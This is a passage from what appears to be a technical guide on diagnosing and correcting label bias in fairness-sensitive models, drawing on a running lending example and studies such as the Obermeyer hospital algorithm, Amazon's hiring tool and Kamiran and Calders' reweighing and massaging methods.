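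Mhasawade and colleagues also warn that fitting a biased label more closely within each group can make a model less fair. In the lending example, giving the model each applicant's group would improve its predictions of the officers' decisions and widen the gap in scores from 10.6 to 20 points.

If no second measure is good enough, the developer needs an audited sample, which is a smaller set of cases where the true outcome, or something much closer to it, is known. The developer should draw the sample at random within each group and include people whom past decision-makers refused. Otherwise the sample will have its own selection problem.

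The required size depends mainly on the smallest gap the developer wants to detect. Let p and q be the true positive rates in the two groups. The number of qualified people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. If a model approves 80% of creditworthy people in group A and 75% in group B, n is about 1,090 creditworthy people per group. Because 60% of the lender's applicants are creditworthy, it would have to audit about 1,820 applicants from each group, which is more than it has. If the rates were 80% and 70%, 290 creditworthy people per group would be enough, or about 480 applicants.

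Some groups may be too small to test for unfair treatment. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates the group size below which even the largest disparity in decision rates could not be statistically significant. In slightly larger groups, only extreme disparities can be significant. If a model refuses 40% of people overall, an auditor could detect unfair treatment of a group of ten only if the model refused at least eight of them. Failing to find a disparity in such a group is not evidence of fairness.

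### How much damage each fault does

Ceccon and colleagues made the most direct comparison of faults by deliberately damaging the training data for eight combinations of data set and protected attribute. They imitated under-representation by removing 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group. They imitated label bias by changing 20%, 80% or all of that group's positive labels to negative. They left the test data unchanged and repeated each experiment ten times.

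The table gives their results for logistic regression on the tabular data and for neural networks on the medical images. The last four columns show the equal-opportunity gap, which is the advantaged group's true positive rate minus the disadvantaged group's. Proxy strength is the probability that a second model, trained to predict the protected attribute from the other inputs, ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

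| Data and protected attribute | Proxy strength | Gap with original data | Gap after removing the group | Gap after flipping 20% of labels | Gap after flipping all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: income (gender) | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Adult: income (marital status) | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| COMPAS: reoffending (race) | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Crime: local violent crime (race) | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
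| Folktables: employment (race) | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| German: credit risk (age) | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| NIH: chest X-rays (gender) | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Fitzpatrick17k: skin conditions (skin type) | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Removing 80% of the disadvantaged group never changed the gap by more than 0.03. Removing the whole group significantly widened it in only two cases, Adult (gender) and the chest X-rays. Label bias did much more harm. Flipping 20% of women's positive labels in the Adult data raised the gap from 0.08 to 0.21, as much as removing all the women did.

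Strong proxies increased the effect of label bias on the gap. When proxy strength was above 0.9, flipping all the positive labels produced gaps of 0.48 to 0.67. In COMPAS and Folktables, where proxy strength was below 0.7, flipping them all did not change the gap significantly. Other differences between the data sets could have affected this comparison, so Ceccon and colleagues also removed the strongest proxies one at a time from individual data sets. Label bias then had less effect on the gap.

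This fits the rule for inherited gaps, in which the label gap is multiplied by how well the inputs separate the groups. It also means that biased labels can do harm even when the inherited gap is small. In Folktables, the model could not easily distinguish the groups, and flipping one group's labels reduced the true positive rate for both groups.

Adding examples with biased labels may even be counterproductive. With 20% of labels flipped, the average gap was smaller in six of the eight cases when the disadvantaged group was absent from the training data. Most of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs, so the evidence is weak. Ceccon and colleagues do not see their results as a reason to neglect collecting diverse data. They suggest using scarce, carefully labelled data from disadvantaged groups first for testing, then for training.

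The experiments are a limited guide to real data. The researchers flipped randomly chosen labels, whereas real decision-makers may treat some members of a group worse than others. The test data were "unbiased" only in the sense that nobody had altered them for the experiment. In COMPAS, for example, the original labels still depend on arrests.

### Three measures of bias in a data set

A developer usually has no unaltered version of the data for comparison. Ceccon and colleagues therefore propose three measures that need only the data set itself:

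- **Representation difference** is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's share.
- **Proxy strength** is the measure in the table above.
- **Separation difference** is meant to detect label bias, and uses the rankings of a model trained on the recorded labels. It is the average of two comparisons. One is how often the model ranks a positive case from the advantaged group above a negative case from the disadvantaged group, minus how often it does so with the groups swapped. The other is how much better it ranks positive cases above negative ones within the advantaged group than within the disadvantaged group.

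In the experiments, each measure generally rose with the fault it was designed to detect and stayed fairly stable when the researchers introduced other faults. The exception was COMPAS, where separation difference barely responded to label bias. The measures also gave some indication of which repair would work. In the Adult data, with marital status as the protected attribute, they indicated strong proxies and considerable label bias, and removing the strongest proxy greatly reduced unfairness. In Folktables, the measures of both faults were low, and removing the strongest proxy made almost no difference.

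The lender's data have a representation difference of zero, because the groups are the same size. Postcode and school together have a proxy strength of 0.90. A model that uses them ranks an approved person from group A above a refused person from group B 90% of the time, counting ties as half, but ranks an approved person from group B above a refused person from group A 10% of the time. Within each group its rankings are no better than chance. The separation difference is therefore about 0.40, the average of 0.79 and 0.

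If the officers had approved everyone who would repay, the model would give all applicants the same score and the separation difference would be zero. So the measure responds to the officers' bias. But it has the same limit as SHAP values, since it would also be 0.40 if the officers had been right to refuse those 200 people. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge this limit and set no thresholds for a worrying result, so for now the measures are more useful for comparing data sets than for passing or failing one.

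### When a relevant factor is missing

A model can penalise a group even if the group's labels are correct and it is well represented in the data. Omitted-variable bias arises when the inputs leave out something that affects the outcome and differs between groups. The model then uses other inputs as proxies for the missing variable.

Suppose, in a variation on the lending example, that the labels correctly record who would repay. In both groups, people with steady jobs repay at a rate of 80% and everyone else at 40%. Half of group A and a quarter of group B have steady jobs, but the lender has no data on employment. A model that uses postcode will score people from the postcode typical of group A at 58% and people from the other postcode at 52%. Someone with a steady job in the second postcode therefore scores 6 points lower than they would in the first, and their score should be 80%. If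 the lender adds employment to the inputs, postcode no longer makes any difference. Correcting labels would not help, because none are wrong.

Amazon's abandoned hiring model may be an example. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that the company began building programs in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The models learned from ten years of résumés, most of which came from men. They marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon made the programs neutral to those terms, but this did not guarantee that they would not discriminate in other ways. The programs also favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. It said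 that its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

The usual explanation is that Amazon's models learned from biased hiring decisions. Isley and colleagues point out that omitted-variable bias could have had the same effect if the models lacked information that was relevant to the job and correlated with gender. Dastin does not report which label Amazon used, so we can't tell from the published account which explanation is right. The models gave little weight to skills that were common among applicants, and they often recommended unqualified people, which fits omitted-variable bias. But one would also expect this from poor labels, and the shortage of women's résumés may have contributed.

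Isley and colleagues found evidence of omitted-variable bias in their study of 1,112 applications to a master's programme. They trained a model to predict the admissions officers' scores, which ran from 4 to 20, from numerical summaries of the application documents. When they changed the names, pronouns and other gender cues in the applications, the model scored the male versions 0.64 points lower on average (margin of error 0.56). The officers' own scores did not differ significantly between men and women who were similar on several hundred criteria that the admissions staff considered important. Models with a broader set of inputs, including better information about past academic performance, also showed almost no bias. Most likely, the document summaries had left out something relevant, and the model was using gender in its place.

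A wrong diagnosis can lead to a harmful repair. When the researchers averaged the model's scores for male and female versions so that both were treated alike, fewer women reached the top of the ranking, even though the officers had not unfairly favoured women.

An audited sample can distinguish label bias from omitted-variable bias. With label bias, the recorded labels differ from the true outcomes more in one group than in the other. With omitted-variable bias, the labels may be equally accurate in both groups, and adding the missing factor reduces the model's dependence on group. Adding a factor is not a safe test by itself, because the factor may also be biased. For example, a prejudiced manager's performance reviews could seem to justify the same manager's hiring decisions.

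Auditors can make the same mistake as developers if they leave out a legitimate factor, and a bigger sample makes the mistake more likely. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) tests an auditing method on simulated cities in which decisions are fair. An audit that allowed for merit but ignored legitimate differences between places wrongly flagged 11% of the cities at a sample size of 400, 16% at 800 and 21% at 1,600. An audit that allowed for the right factors flagged about 5% at every size.

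### Tracing errors to training examples

Once a developer suspects label bias, it helps to know which labels to check. The obvious method is to remove one training example, retrain the model and see how a particular prediction changes. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that doing this for every example usually takes too much computation. Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining. If L is the model's error on a single example, the influence of training example j on test example k is

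influence = −∇L(k)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(j)

Here ∇L is the rate at which the error changes with each of the model's parameters, and H describes the curvature of the average error over the training data. A positive value means that giving example j more weight would increase the error on example k. A developer can average the values over all the test cases the model gets wrong, then check the labels of the training examples with the highest averages.

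Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, tried this on images of handwritten digits. They relabelled 20% of the nines as fours and trained a small network to tell the two apart. One cutoff flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and 0.4% of the correct ones. The method worked less well on chest X-rays, where they changed 20% of the positive labels for fluid around the lungs to negative. Wrong labels still tended to have higher influence, but many correct ones also had high influence. For one misclassified X-ray, three of the ten most harmful training examples had wrong labels. To save computation, the researchers calculated H only for the network's last layer, which may partly explain the weaker result.

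The choice of score also matters. Myrtakis (2025) found in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* that self-influence, an example's effect on the model's error for that same example, was effective at finding wrong labels. Some other scores were misleading because positive and negative influences cancelled out. None of the scores could identify examples that were unusual but correctly labelled.

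Tracing requires correct labels for the test cases. Suppose the lender's model approves a creditworthy person in group B whom the officers had refused. A test on the officers' labels counts this as an error, and the most "harmful" training examples will be similar people whom the officers had rightly approved. Removing these examples would discard good labels, so the lender should trace errors only on audited cases.

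Parikh and colleagues used a method that needs no correct labels. They trained a model on part of the data, used it to predict the rest, and flagged labels that conflicted with its confident predictions. Their estimate of label error for women was 3.1% when they altered none of the women's outlines, 9.3% when they altered a quarter, and 15.0% when they altered half. The estimate for men stayed around 3%. When they altered every woman's outline, the signal weakened because the model had learned the errors. In a set of skin photographs, the estimates were 13.9% for lighter skin and 27.2% for darker skin before the researchers altered anything. Wrong labels could explain the difference, but so could harder images or a different style of annotation.

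*Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) describes another diagnostic, which changes a few training labels to see whether the model's decision about a particular person would change. If correcting a few doubtful refusals in group B would turn an applicant's refusal into an approval, the lender has reason to review that case. Removing the influence of traced examples from a trained model is a separate problem.

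### Deciding which fault dominates

With an audited sample, the lender can divide the gap in its records into a real difference and label bias. The recorded approval rates are 60% for group A and 40% for group B. If the audit found that 60% of group A and 50% of group B would repay, 10 points of the gap would be real and 10 would be label bias. Distinguishing repayment rates of 60% and 50% requires about 385 applicants from each group, far fewer than the lender would need to detect a 5-point gap in true positive rates.

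The lender should then consider how much of the label bias reaches the model's scores, which depends on how well the inputs separate the groups. With both postcode and school as inputs, the separation is 0.529, so a label gap of 10 points produces an inherited gap of 5.3. If the separation were only 0.05, the inherited gap would be half a point. In that case, better labels could still make the scores more accurate for everyone but would do little to narrow the difference between groups.

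To test for under-representation, the developer can train the model on a quarter, half and then all of a group's examples, and measure its errors for that group on the audited sample each time. If the errors are still falling with all the examples, collecting more should help. If they have levelled off, something else is the cause. To test for inaccurate features, the developer can measure some of the inputs again by a better method, such as a blood sample instead of a fingertip oxygen reading, and compare the size of the measurement errors in each group.

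The data may have several faults at once. Label bias is usually the one to deal with first, because otherwise the developer would be paying for new examples that have the same bias, since they come from the same decision-makers.

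## Getting better labels or predicting a different outcome

A developer who finds label bias can correct the labels or train the model to predict something else. Both fixes address the source of the bias, so the inputs, training algorithm and decision threshold can stay as they are. The hard part is finding or creating information that the original label lacks. The best-known case is a hospital algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their health.

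### The hospital algorithm

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial score that a large academic hospital used to choose patients for a care-management programme. Such programmes give people with complex illnesses extra appointments and dedicated nurses. Their data covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

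At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the Black and White patients at the threshold were equally sick. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

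The algorithm used insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to have average costs of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' costs were $1,801 lower per year. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the likely reasons include transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. Because of this gap in spending, a model that predicted cost accurately was bound to underestimate how ill Black patients were.

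The researchers then trained three new models, again without race, changing only the label. The table shows what the top 3% of patients ranked by each model accounted for in data held back from training. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays, and "chronic conditions" are those that flared up during the year.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
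|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. The patients selected with the new label accounted for about a quarter less of total spending, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme partly to save money. But they accounted for only very slightly less of the avoidable costs, which care management is best placed to reduce.

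Doctors made most of the enrolment decisions and could have corrected the score, but they did so only slightly. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 29.2% if it had picked the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company tried replacing future cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, while keeping the existing inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

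### What happened afterwards

In the 2019 paper, the researchers described the new label as a first step and said they hoped to include the improvements in a future version. New York's financial and health regulators reacted sooner. In a letter quoted in FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, they told the company to show that its product, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or stop using it. In Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms* (2021), Obermeyer said that changing the label had produced similar results with other partners, some of them outside health care.

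The rest of the industry was slower to change. Obermeyer (2024), in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, testimony to the US Senate Finance Committee, said many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today". Many developers were still selling predictions of cost as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs". The testimony gives no count, so it's unclear how common these algorithms are. Obermeyer wanted public programmes to pay only for algorithms whose developers state what the algorithm predicts, and to check its accuracy in each group.

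Hospitals may have to insist on this themselves. A US rule bans discrimination through "patient care decision support tools", but *SDOH Data as Health Care Data* calls the legal position "in flux". In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, Runquist (2026) writes that federal requirements are being narrowed, and offers hospital leaders sample contract clauses and a checklist to use before buying a tool.

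Some hospitals have built models with other labels. In *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) tested one at UC Davis Health that predicts hospital stays and emergency visits over the next 12 months. Among 114,311 patients, Black and Hispanic patients went to hospital more often than White patients with the same predicted risk, as did people from the least healthy neighbourhoods compared with people from the healthiest. A single cutoff therefore gave these groups lower priority than their risk warranted. The researchers measured this error against the model's own label, so label bias cannot explain it. They suggest that the model lacked information about social circumstances and complex health needs, which a better label would not supply.

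### Choosing among candidate labels

A developer who has written down the true outcome should next list every available measure of it. The lender in the running example has at least four candidates:

| Candidate label | Who has one | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's approval | Every applicant | It repeats the officers' bias |
| Repayment of this lender's loan | Approved applicants | It is missing for everyone the officers refused |
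| Repayment of other lenders' loans | Applicants who borrowed elsewhere | Other lenders may have charged one group more |
| New review of the application | Every applicant reviewed | Reviewers may share the officers' assumptions |

The developer should compare each candidate label with the true outcome in an audited sample and calculate its average error for each group. The difference between the groups' errors matters more for fairness than the size of either error. A label that was 10 points too low in both groups would create no inherited gap, and the lender could correct it by adding 10 points to everyone's score.

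A developer without an audited sample can at least screen candidate labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure called AEquity. Among people with the same label, it estimates how many examples a small neural network would need to learn the patterns in each group's data. If the label picks out similar people in both groups, the estimates should be close. In a test on 1,024 patients, the estimates for Black and White patients differed by a factor of about 1.4 among those with high total costs, but did not differ significantly among those with many chronic conditions. This agrees with the earlier study, but close estimates don't prove that a label is correct. They could also be close if the label was badly wrong in the same way for everyone, and they could differ for a correct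 label if the two groups had different illnesses.

### Reviewing past decisions

If no existing measure is good enough, the lender can pay people to judge the old applications again. The reviewers should not see the applicant's group, name, postcode or school, or the officer's decision. Blinding is rarely complete, as the experiment with disguised master's applications showed.

Using several reviewers reduces random mistakes. If each reviewer is wrong on 20% of applications, independently of the others, a majority vote of three is wrong on 10.4% and a majority vote of five on about 5.8%. But voting does not correct a mistake that the reviewers share. If all of them believe that belonging to a community savings club is a bad sign, the labels will reflect that belief, and the reviewers' agreement will make the labels look reliable.

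The lender should get reviewers to check approvals as well as refusals, in both groups. Reviewing only group B's refusals could raise that group's approval rate but never lower it, even if the officers had wrongly approved some applicants as well as wrongly refused others. At 20 minutes per review, reviewing all 2,000 applications three times would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of one person's work.

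Sometimes the person being labeled is the better judge. In *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias*, a 2023 Commonwealth Fund interview, Obermeyer describes research on knee X-rays. Black patients report more pain than White patients whose knees look the same to a radiologist. The standard grading system for knee arthritis dates from studies of English coal miners in the 1940s and 1950s. Obermeyer and his colleagues trained a model to predict the pain patients reported instead of the radiologist's grade. Its scores explained pain better than the grades did in all patients, and the improvement was largest for pain that Black patients reported and radiologists had not explained.

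### Combining a small audit with the full records

An audited sample is usually too small to train a model alone, but a lender can use it to correct the larger data set. Suppose the lender uses other lenders' records to check a random 150 of the 600 people refused in group B, and finds that 50 would have repaid. A similar check finds no wrongful refusals in group A. The lender can then change the label of every refused applicant in group B from 0 to one third, the estimated chance that the person would repay. The average label in group B becomes 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.6, the same as in group A, and the inherited gap disappears even if the model still uses postcode and school.

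The correction also helps with savings club membership, which the officers' labels had made look like a bad sign. Members now score 64.4% and everyone else 58.5%, compared with true repayment rates of 70% and 56.7%. The difference is still too small, but members correctly score higher. A lender with money for 500 loans would give them all to members, and 350 would repay, up from about 283 under the original labels.

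The remaining error arises because the lender used one correction for the whole group, although 43.75% of the refused members would repay and only 25% of the refused non-members would. Separate corrections would give the true rates, but each would depend on fewer audited people, so the margin of error would rise from about 7.5 percentage points for the whole group to 12 for members and 9 for non-members. The lender should also set aside some audited cases for testing, because a correction will seem more accurate than it is on the cases used to calculate it.

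### When refused applicants have no outcome

Repayment seems a much better label than an officer's opinion, but the lender has it only for people who received loans. In the running example, the officers refused everyone who would not repay, so all 1,000 borrowers repaid. A model trained on their records would give every applicant a score of 100%. If the lender then approved all 2,000 applicants, 800 would default. Real loan officers make mistakes in both directions, so real data are less extreme, but they still cover only people whom someone already judged safe.

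Lenders try to fill the gap with reject inference, which means estimating what refused applicants would have done. A common version assumes that they would repay at the same rate as approved applicants with the same recorded features. This is reasonable if the officers relied only on what is in the records. It fails if they also used something they did not record, such as an impression from an interview or a prejudice. The running example shows how much the assumption matters:

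| Assumption about refused applicants | Estimated repayment rate, group A | Estimated repayment rate, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None would repay | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| They would repay at the same rate as approved applicants | 100% | 100% | none |
| 20% would repay in each group | 68% | 52% | 16 points |
| *Truth: none in group A, one third in group B* | *60%* | *60%* | *none* |

The first assumption restores the officers' labels. The third is correct on average, because 200 of the 1,000 refused applicants would repay, but it leaves most of the false gap. To remove the gap, the lender would need to know that the officers had treated the groups differently, and it cannot learn this from the repayment records.

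The lender can get the missing evidence by approving a random sample of the refused applicants. Suppose it approves a tenth of them, 40 from group A and 60 from group B. On average, none of the 40 will repay and 20 of the 60 will. Each borrower represents ten refused applicants, so the lender can estimate that its officers wrongly refused 200 people in group B. The estimate is rough, with a margin of error of 12 percentage points on the share of group B's refusals that were wrong.

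If a repaid loan earns $1,000 and a default costs $1,200, the lender would lose $76,000 overall on the 100 random loans. The 80 people who default would also be harmed, because they would have debts they can't pay and worse credit records. The lender can limit both its losses and the harm to borrowers by making the loans smaller and by choosing applicants near the approval threshold more often, as long as it records each person's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. The lender learns nothing directly about people who have no chance of selection.

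Lenders can get evidence more cheaply under certain conditions. If applications reach officers at random and some officers are more lenient than others, the additional people whom lenient officers approve show how borderline applicants behave. Other lenders' records cover some refused applicants, but not those whom every lender refused.

Employers have the same problem because they see the job performance only of people they hired. An employer can learn more at lower cost by giving a few randomly chosen rejected applicants an interview or a paid trial task instead of a job. The label may still be poor. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that race and gender biases affect both of the usual labels in hiring (past employment decisions and supervisors' ratings).

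Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) warn that selective labels and measurement error can interact. For example, if an employer hired both ordinary and exceptional men but only exceptional women, and supervisors then underrated the women, the two kinds of discrimination could cancel out in the data, which would seem fair because both groups had the same average rating.

### Retraining on the model's own decisions

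A developer who corrects the labels once can lose the benefit when the model is retrained. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes how records of past decisions and outcomes feed into new models, which then inform later decisions. If the model influences which labels enter the records, its errors can end up in the training data for the next version.

With a threshold of 55%, the lender's original model approved 64% of group A and 4% of group B, because it approved only people whose postcode and school were both typical of group A. If the lender uses these approvals as labels for the next model, the gap between the groups in the training data grows from 20 percentage points to 60. Postcode and school now predict the label perfectly, so the new model will make the same decisions, and so will every model after it. Using repayment as the label would not prevent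 this, because the lender would have new repayment records only for the people it approved.

Predictive policing can create the same cycle. A model trained on police records predicts where officers will record crime, which depends partly on where they look. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime and share ten patrols, and each patrol records ten offences a year in either district. Past policing was uneven, so the records show 60 offences in the first district and 40 in the second. If the model assigns patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the first district gets six and the second gets four. The patrols then record 60 and 40 offences again, which makes the model appear accurate.

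The disparity grows if the police concentrate patrols more heavily on the places with the highest predictions. For example, if they assigned patrols in proportion to the square of recorded crime, the first district's share of patrols would be 69% in the first year, 84% in the second and 96% in the third, although crime in the two districts is still equal.

Information that does not depend on patrols can weaken the cycle. If half of all recorded offences came from residents' reports, split equally between the districts, and the police assigned patrols in proportion to each district's total, the first district's excess share would halve every year, from 10 percentage points to 5 and then 2.5. This would work only if residents of both districts were equally willing to report crime. The police could also divide recorded offences by the number of patrols, which gives ten per patrol in each district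 and removes the false difference at once. A patrol may not find the same share of offences everywhere, so assigning some patrols at random would be a useful check.

Obermeyer's Senate testimony describes a similar risk in health insurance. If insurers unfairly denied some patients' claims in the past, a model trained on those decisions will keep denying such claims on a much larger scale. To guard against this, a developer should record which labels depended on the model's own decisions and keep collecting outcomes that did not depend on them.

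### When the better label is biased too

The number of chronic conditions in a patient's records is also an imperfect measure of health. A condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so people with poor access to care may have illnesses that do not appear there. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* documents a related problem with family history of disease, an input that records understate to different degrees for different racial groups.

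The case for replacing cost still holds despite this objection. If doctors miss more illnesses in Black patients, the true difference in health at the 97th percentile is larger than 26.3%, and a model trained on recorded conditions corrects too little of the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues also compared laboratory results and blood pressure readings, which do not depend on a doctor's diagnosis. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. These measures have gaps too, since people who never had a test have no result, but their separate faults are unlikely to all skew the results in the same direction.

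An imperfect replacement label can still be useful, because any reduction in the label gap reduces the inherited gap in proportion. However, a developer needs outside evidence that the new label's error is smaller, because a label can seem closer to the true outcome without being more accurate for every group. For example, a fingertip oxygen reading measures illness more directly than a hospital bill does, but it is less accurate on darker skin.

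The developer may also have misidentified the outcome that matters. A care-management programme should ideally choose the patients it would help most, and hospitals assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs. But some moderately ill patients may gain much more from extra appointments than some very ill ones. To find out whom the programme helps most, the hospital would have to compare what happens to similar patients with and without it, for example by assigning places at random among people near the threshold. Better health records cannot replace this comparison. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* approaches the same hospital problem differently, by examining how the choice of inputs affects which patients a model selects.

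## Reweighting and relabelling existing data

A lender that can't check its old refusals or find another label can still change how much each record counts, or change some of the labels. Every method for doing this replaces the missing information with an assumption. Some assume that both groups would repay at the same rate, and others assume a particular error rate for the officers.

### Reweighing

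Reweighing gives each record a weight so that group and label are no longer related. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, calculate one weight for each combination of group and label:

weight = (share of people in the group × share of people with the label) / share of people with both

In the lending example, group A has 600 approvals and 400 refusals, and group B has 400 approvals and 600 refusals. Half of the applicants belong to each group and half were approved, so if group and approval were unrelated, each of the four combinations would make up 25% of the records. Approved members of A and refused members of B make up 30% each, so each of these records counts as 25/30, or 0.83. Refused members of A and approved members of B make up 20% each, so each of these records counts as 25/20, or 1.25. With these weights, each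 group has a total of 500 approvals and 500 refusals.

A model trained on these records gives everyone a score of 50%, even if it uses postcode and school. The gap has gone, but the score is still 10 points below the true repayment rate of 60%. Reweighing keeps the overall share of approvals the same, so the officers' 200 wrongful refusals still lower the average. Kamiran and Calders designed it this way for lenders and universities that can accept only a fixed number of people.

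Deleting postcode and school also produced a score of 50% for everyone. Unlike deletion, reweighing can correct what the model learns from other inputs. In the version of the example where the model sees only savings club membership, members scored 46.7% and everyone else 51.1% on the officers' labels. After reweighing, members score 56.8% and everyone else 47.7%. Both scores are too low, but members now correctly rank higher, so a lender with limited money would lend to them first.

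The lender could instead leave group A alone and raise only the weight of group B's approvals until B has the same share of positive labels as A. Each approval in B would then count 2.25 times, because 400 × 2.25 = 900, and 900 out of 1,500 is 60%. Everyone would score 60%, which is correct. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves that this method works well in a model of label bias where the errors affect only the disadvantaged group. To use it, the lender has to know that the officers were too harsh on B rather than too generous to A, because the records look the same in both cases.

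Reweighing is easy to try. AIF360, a Python toolkit for fairness, includes it as a ready-made function.

### Massaging

Massaging changes labels instead of weights. It turns some refusals in the disadvantaged group into approvals and the same number of approvals in the other group into refusals. The number needed in each group is

gap in approval rates × size of A × size of B / total

which for the lender is 0.2 × 1,000 × 1,000 / 2,000 = 100. Both groups then have 500 approvals.

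To choose the 100, Kamiran and Calders train a model on the original labels and use it to rank people. They promote the refused applicants with the highest scores and demote the approved applicants with the lowest. People near the decision boundary are the most doubtful cases, so changing their labels should reduce accuracy the least. In a worked example with ten job applicants, four of the five men and two of the five women have a positive label. Swapping the labels of the highest-scoring rejected woman, at 40%, and the lowest-scoring accepted man, at 69%, is enough to give each group three positive labels.

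Massaging raises the number of wrong labels in the lender's data from 200 to about 333. The officers made no mistakes in group A, so all 100 demotions are wrong. In group B, a third of the refused applicants would repay, but neither postcode nor school helps to identify them, so only about 33 of the 100 promotions are right. Even if the ranking selected only creditworthy people for promotion, 200 labels would still be wrong, 100 in each group.

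The ranking can also reintroduce bias through the proxies. If the ranking model uses postcode and school but not group, it will promote the members of B whose postcode and school are typical of A, and demote the members of A whose postcode and school are typical of B. Both groups have a 50% approval rate in the new labels, but postcode and school now predict approval better than before. A model retrained on these labels gives group A an average score of 57.4% and group B 42.6%, a gap of 14.8 points, compared with 10.6 before massaging. If the ranking model also uses group, and learns that postcode and school make no difference within each group, the choice of whom to promote or demote is effectively random and the retrained model gives everyone 50%. The example is extreme, because the inputs contain no information about repayment, but it shows why a lender should measure the gap in the retrained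 model's scores and not just in the labels.

### Resampling and synthetic examples

For training algorithms that can't use weights, resampling gets a similar result by duplicating and removing records. The lender would remove 100 of the 600 approved members of A, duplicate 100 of the 400 refused ones, and do the reverse in B. Uniform sampling chooses at random which records to remove or duplicate, while preferential sampling starts with those nearest the decision boundary.

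A developer can also create new records. SMOTE, a widely used method, makes a synthetic example by taking a point between a real example and one of its near neighbours with the same label. With 500 synthetic approvals added to group B, the lender would have 900 approvals out of 1,500, the same as with a weight of 2.25. But the synthetic applicants would be blends of people the officers had approved, so they would add no information about the 200 creditworthy people the officers refused. If those people differ from the approved ones, a model will still undervalue them.

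### Accuracy on the wrong labels

Kamiran and Calders tested their methods on the Adult census data, with sex as the protected attribute. A decision tree trained on the original records predicted high incomes 16.5 percentage points more often for men than for women. Deleting the sex attribute left the gap at 16.7 points. Preferential sampling cut it to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. Massaging and preferential sampling generally gave a better trade-off between the gap and accuracy than reweighing and uniform sampling. Changing the data had more effect on algorithms that are sensitive to individual records, such as decision trees.

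The researchers altered only the training data and scored every model on the recorded labels, so accuracy here means agreement with the records. In the lending example, a model that copied the officers' decisions would be 100% accurate. A model that approved only the 1,200 people who would repay, and all of them, would be 90% accurate, because it would disagree with the officers about 200 people. Kamiran and Calders prove that a model that matches the labels perfectly must lose this much accuracy when the gap is removed. With two groups of equal size, each percentage point removed from the gap lowers accuracy by half a point. They concede that insisting on accuracy is debatable when the labels come from a biased process, but argue that any other test would need assumptions about which labels are wrong.

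### When the groups really differ

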